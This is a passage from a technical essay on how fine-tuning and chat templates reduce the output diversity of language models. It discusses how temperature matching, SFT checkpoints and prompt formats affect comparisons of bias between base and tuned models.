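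*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar change across fourteen models. When the request for a metaphor about time was inside the chat template, the models mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

Neither experiment measures how much of the difference between base and tuned models is due to the template. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It compares stories that five pairs of base and tuned models wrote from 53 writing prompts. The base models received a text-completion prompt, and the tuned models received both that prompt and a chat version. When both used the completion prompt, the tuned models' stories were less varied than the base models' on every measure calculated within each writing prompt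 (p < 0.001). The chat version reduced variety further (p < 0.01), except on one measure of wording for Llama 3.1 8B.

So tuning and the template each reduced variety. The p-values show that both reductions were consistent across the writing prompts, but not how large they were. With the completion prompt alone, the base models often produced repetitive text or something other than a story, so Peeperkorn and colleagues included the first 20 tokens of a human-written story in every prompt. The 50 samples for each writing prompt had 50 different openings, which added some variety to all the conditions.

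In a separate comparison, Springer and colleagues found that tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models under every prompting method they tried. A difference in prompt format may add to the loss of variety, but it is unlikely to be the only cause.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, argue that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and not its output format. They made reasoning versions of Olmo 3 skip their written reasoning by starting each answer with an empty reasoning section. Accuracy fell, by as much as 32% on geometry problems, but on nearly all tasks the final answers became no more varied. This is good evidence that the written reasoning wasn't causing the loss. The experiment didn't test the chat template, so its result is compatible with the effect Yun and colleagues found.

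### Branching factor and borrowed openings

Yang and colleagues measure variety with the branching factor, the effective number of likely next tokens at each step. It equals 2 raised to the average entropy per token in bits. A branching factor of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, an entropy of about 3.6 bits. A factor of 1.2 corresponds to about 0.26 bits.

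In their Llama models, the branching factor was typically two to five times lower after tuning. The difference was greatest at the beginning of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. But the tuned models used their official chat templates, and Yun and colleagues found that the template alone lowers entropy even when the model stays the same, especially in the early steps. The template may therefore account for some of the early drop.

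The text before a token can also change the branching factor without any change in the model. When Yang and colleagues replaced the start of the context with random tokens, the branching factor jumped in both base and tuned models, then fell again as the models continued from their own text. In another test, a model with a task and a partial plan received feedback about its progress. Feedback that contradicted the plan raised the branching factor more than feedback that everything was going as expected.

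Yang and colleagues used a different intervention to test whether a base model already contains the narrow distributions of a tuned one. Llama 3 70B, a base model, wrote most of each answer, but wherever its most likely token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came near the start of the answer, and the base model's branching factor fell. They conclude that tuning mainly steers a model towards stylistic openings, such as "Sure", after which the base model would have been predictable anyway.

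The result supports that explanation, but the procedure inserts words where the base model is uncertain, so each insertion settles a choice that would have led to varied text. Words from another *base* model might lower the branching factor too. Repeating the procedure with words from Llama 3 8B Base would show how much of the drop depends on the tuned style.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. Given the same preceding text, the two models' next-token probabilities differed most in the first two positions and were close after that. In Olmo-3-7B, training raised the probability of opening with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65. The training rewarded correct mathematics and used no human ratings, so preference tuning may change more than the opening.

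For a bias test, these findings suggest giving the base model a short, neutral opening taken from the tuned model's answers. If its bias score then matches the tuned model's, tuning may have changed mainly how the answer begins. The opening must not favour an option, and the experimenter should select it carefully. Wang and colleagues chose the opening that made the sampled answers agree most often. In a bias test, that rule would favour openings that sharpen the answers, so the opening would produce some of the sharpening that the temperature is meant to produce.

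An opening that works for one base model may fail for another. Qwen3-14B's best opening used "Alright" instead of "Okay". Wang and colleagues retrained Olmo-3-7B on edited data in which "Okay" introduced questions. The "Okay" opening then made the model write a new question instead of solving the given one, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%.

For answers longer than a few tokens, entropy comparisons also depend on length. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, point out that tuned models often write longer answers, so entropy per token and total entropy can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a base model writes 20 tokens at 1 bit each and a tuned model writes 100 at 0.3 bits each. The tuned model has less entropy per token but more in total, 30 bits against 20. A researcher would have to lower the base model's temperature to match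 entropy per token but raise it to match total entropy. One-letter answers avoid this problem because their length doesn't vary.

### A match made under one prompt

Entropy therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A temperature that matches two models' entropy under one prompt may not match it under another, as this invented example shows.

| Model and prompt | Probability of the $3,000 | Base temperature that matches it |
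|---|---|---|
| Base, plain prompt | 0.60 | 1 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Tuned, chat template | 0.90 | 0.18 |

An experimenter who compares the base model in plain text with the tuned model in its template would fit T = 0.18 and attribute all of the sharpening to tuning. In this example, tuning multiplies the log odds by 2.7, and the template doubles them again. If they then used T = 0.18 in a new test with plain prompts, the base model would choose the $3,000 90% of the time and the tuned model only 75%. Tuning would appear to have *reduced* the preference for certainty.

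The items used to fit the temperature therefore have to share the bias test's template and any examples. Even then, the models are matched only for that format. Repeating the whole procedure in a second format would show whether the remaining gap between the models is stable across formats.

### What each remedy introduces

The simplest remedy is to give both models the same plain prompt, but the tuned model was trained on a different format. Yun and colleagues measured the effect of removing that format with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they tuned themselves. With the chat template, it solved 39% of a set of school math problems. With a plain prompt it solved 24%, about the same as the base model's 26%. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31% to 16%, close to the base model's 18%. If a base and a tuned model have similar bias scores under a plain prompt, the reason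 may be that the prompt keeps the tuned model from behaving as it was tuned to.

The plain prompt isn't always a handicap. The same model wrote correct code more often with it (30% against 16%), so the experimenter has to check the prompt's effect on the bias task itself.

Researchers who can train a model can do better by using the plain format for both tuning and testing. Yun and colleagues also did this, and the resulting model solved 44% of the mathematics problems. They report that its answers were about as varied as those of the template-trained model with a plain prompt. That holds for some tasks, but on two of the three story tasks its variety was closer to the template result. Some of the variety that appears when researchers remove a template may therefore come from the mismatch with training rather than the absence of special markers.

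A tuned model can also reply to a plain completion prompt instead of completing it, a problem that base models avoid. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tests whether an irrelevant concept in a prompt influences how a model completes a sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave conversational replies about a third of the time, such as calling the prompt a trick question. The study then gave Gemini a stricter instruction in both the control and treatment prompts. That protects the comparison between Gemini's two conditions, but comparisons between Gemini and other models now include a difference in wording.

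Testing both models in both formats gives four conditions and separates more of these effects. Shapira and colleagues did this in their games, and the base models kept their lead whichever format the models shared. If tuning changes the bias score by a similar amount in both formats, the template probably isn't responsible. If the amounts differ, the effect of tuning depends on the format, so there is no single effect that temperature could explain. The least reliable condition is usually the base model in the chat template, where it may not answer the question at all, so the share of valid answers is needed for all four conditions.

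Some recent base models have already been trained on assistant-style text. According to Wang and colleagues, the late pretraining data for Olmo-3-7B includes synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which begin with "Okay". Such a model may handle a chat prompt well, but it is also a less pure example of a model before tuning.

Examples in the prompt can teach a base model the format without changing its weights. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 13B performed near chance on many tasks without examples. With solved examples in the prompt, its results across tasks correlated significantly with those of instruction-tuned versions.

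Their examples came from the same task as the question, which would be a mistake in a bias test because solved lottery questions, for example, would show the model which lotteries to prefer. Unrelated examples avoid this, and they were enough to raise base Mistral's certainty score to its tuned version's level. But if most of the examples have B as the answer, the model may learn to answer B, so the correct letters should be balanced and their order varied. The tuned model needs the same examples, and the experimenter has to fit the temperature with them in place, because Yang and colleagues found that a more informative prompt usually lowers the branching factor but sometimes raises it.

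When a method scores a fixed list of answers, the model doesn't have to write anything, but rescaling the scores over that list hides cases where the model misunderstood the prompt. *Surface Form Competition* points out that the model also can't consider the options together when each answer's text is scored separately. Listing the options with letters in the prompt solves this but introduces a preference for certain positions.

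Plečko and colleagues control for option position by averaging over every order of the options, or over 120 random orders when there are more than 120. The average is a fair summary of a model that responds to content. But a model that picks the second of two options 95% of the time, regardless of content, averages 50% for each option on every question and so appears to have no preference between them. Separate results for each order would reveal the problem.

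### Cooling the SFT checkpoint

Replacing the base model with the SFT checkpoint, the model saved just before preference tuning, removes many of these difficulties. The checkpoint already answers questions and uses the same chat template as the final model, so the experimenter can test both in the same format and get a high share of valid answers. It is also normally the reference model in the formula that relates preference tuning to temperature. If a gap from the final model remains after lowering the checkpoint's temperature, that is much better evidence about preference tuning than a gap that remains after doing the same to the base model.

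The amount of sharpening left to explain depends on the model. Karouzos and colleagues tracked semantic diversity through the tuning of two Olmo 3 lines on 15 tasks. In the Think line, which was trained on written reasoning, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4 percentage points. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% and DPO another 23 points. All the models ran at T = 0.6, so the shares might differ at T = 1.

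Whether SFT or DPO has the stronger effect can depend on the measure, even for the same model. Yang and colleagues found that SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% on story writing, compared with 20.5% for DPO. Peeperkorn and colleagues also used stories but found that DPO had the stronger effect on the same model. The branching factor measures uncertainty at each token, whereas Peeperkorn and colleagues compared finished stories, and a model can choose its words less predictably while telling much the same story. Neither result can replace a measurement on the bias questions.

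If the SFT checkpoint already puts nearly all its probability on one answer, lowering the temperature has little effect, so the test needs items on which that checkpoint still spreads probability across answers.

The experimenter also needs the right checkpoint. The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, and it recovered some of the variety that the Think model had lost. Using the Think checkpoint at a lower temperature as the control for the final Instruct model would therefore mix the effect of preference tuning with that of a second round of SFT.

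The main limitation of this control is that it can't detect a bias that SFT added. Suppose the base model has a certainty score of 0.05. After SFT, the model picks the $3,000 in 50% of control prompts and 75% of treatment prompts, for a score of 0.25. After preference tuning, the rates are 50% and 85%, for a score of 0.35. Cooling the SFT checkpoint to about T = 0.63 reproduces the final rates, so preference tuning appears only to have sharpened the answers. That may be correct, but two-thirds of the rise in the score happened before preference tuning began. Measuring that earlier rise still requires comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint, with all the format problems that comparison has.

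A rise in bias during SFT also does not rule out the influence of raters, because the example answers often come from other tuned models. Olmo 3's SFT data included outputs from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 for the Think line, and from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 for the Instruct line. If raters gave one of those models a bias, its answers could pass the bias on through SFT, and the cooled SFT checkpoint would already have it.
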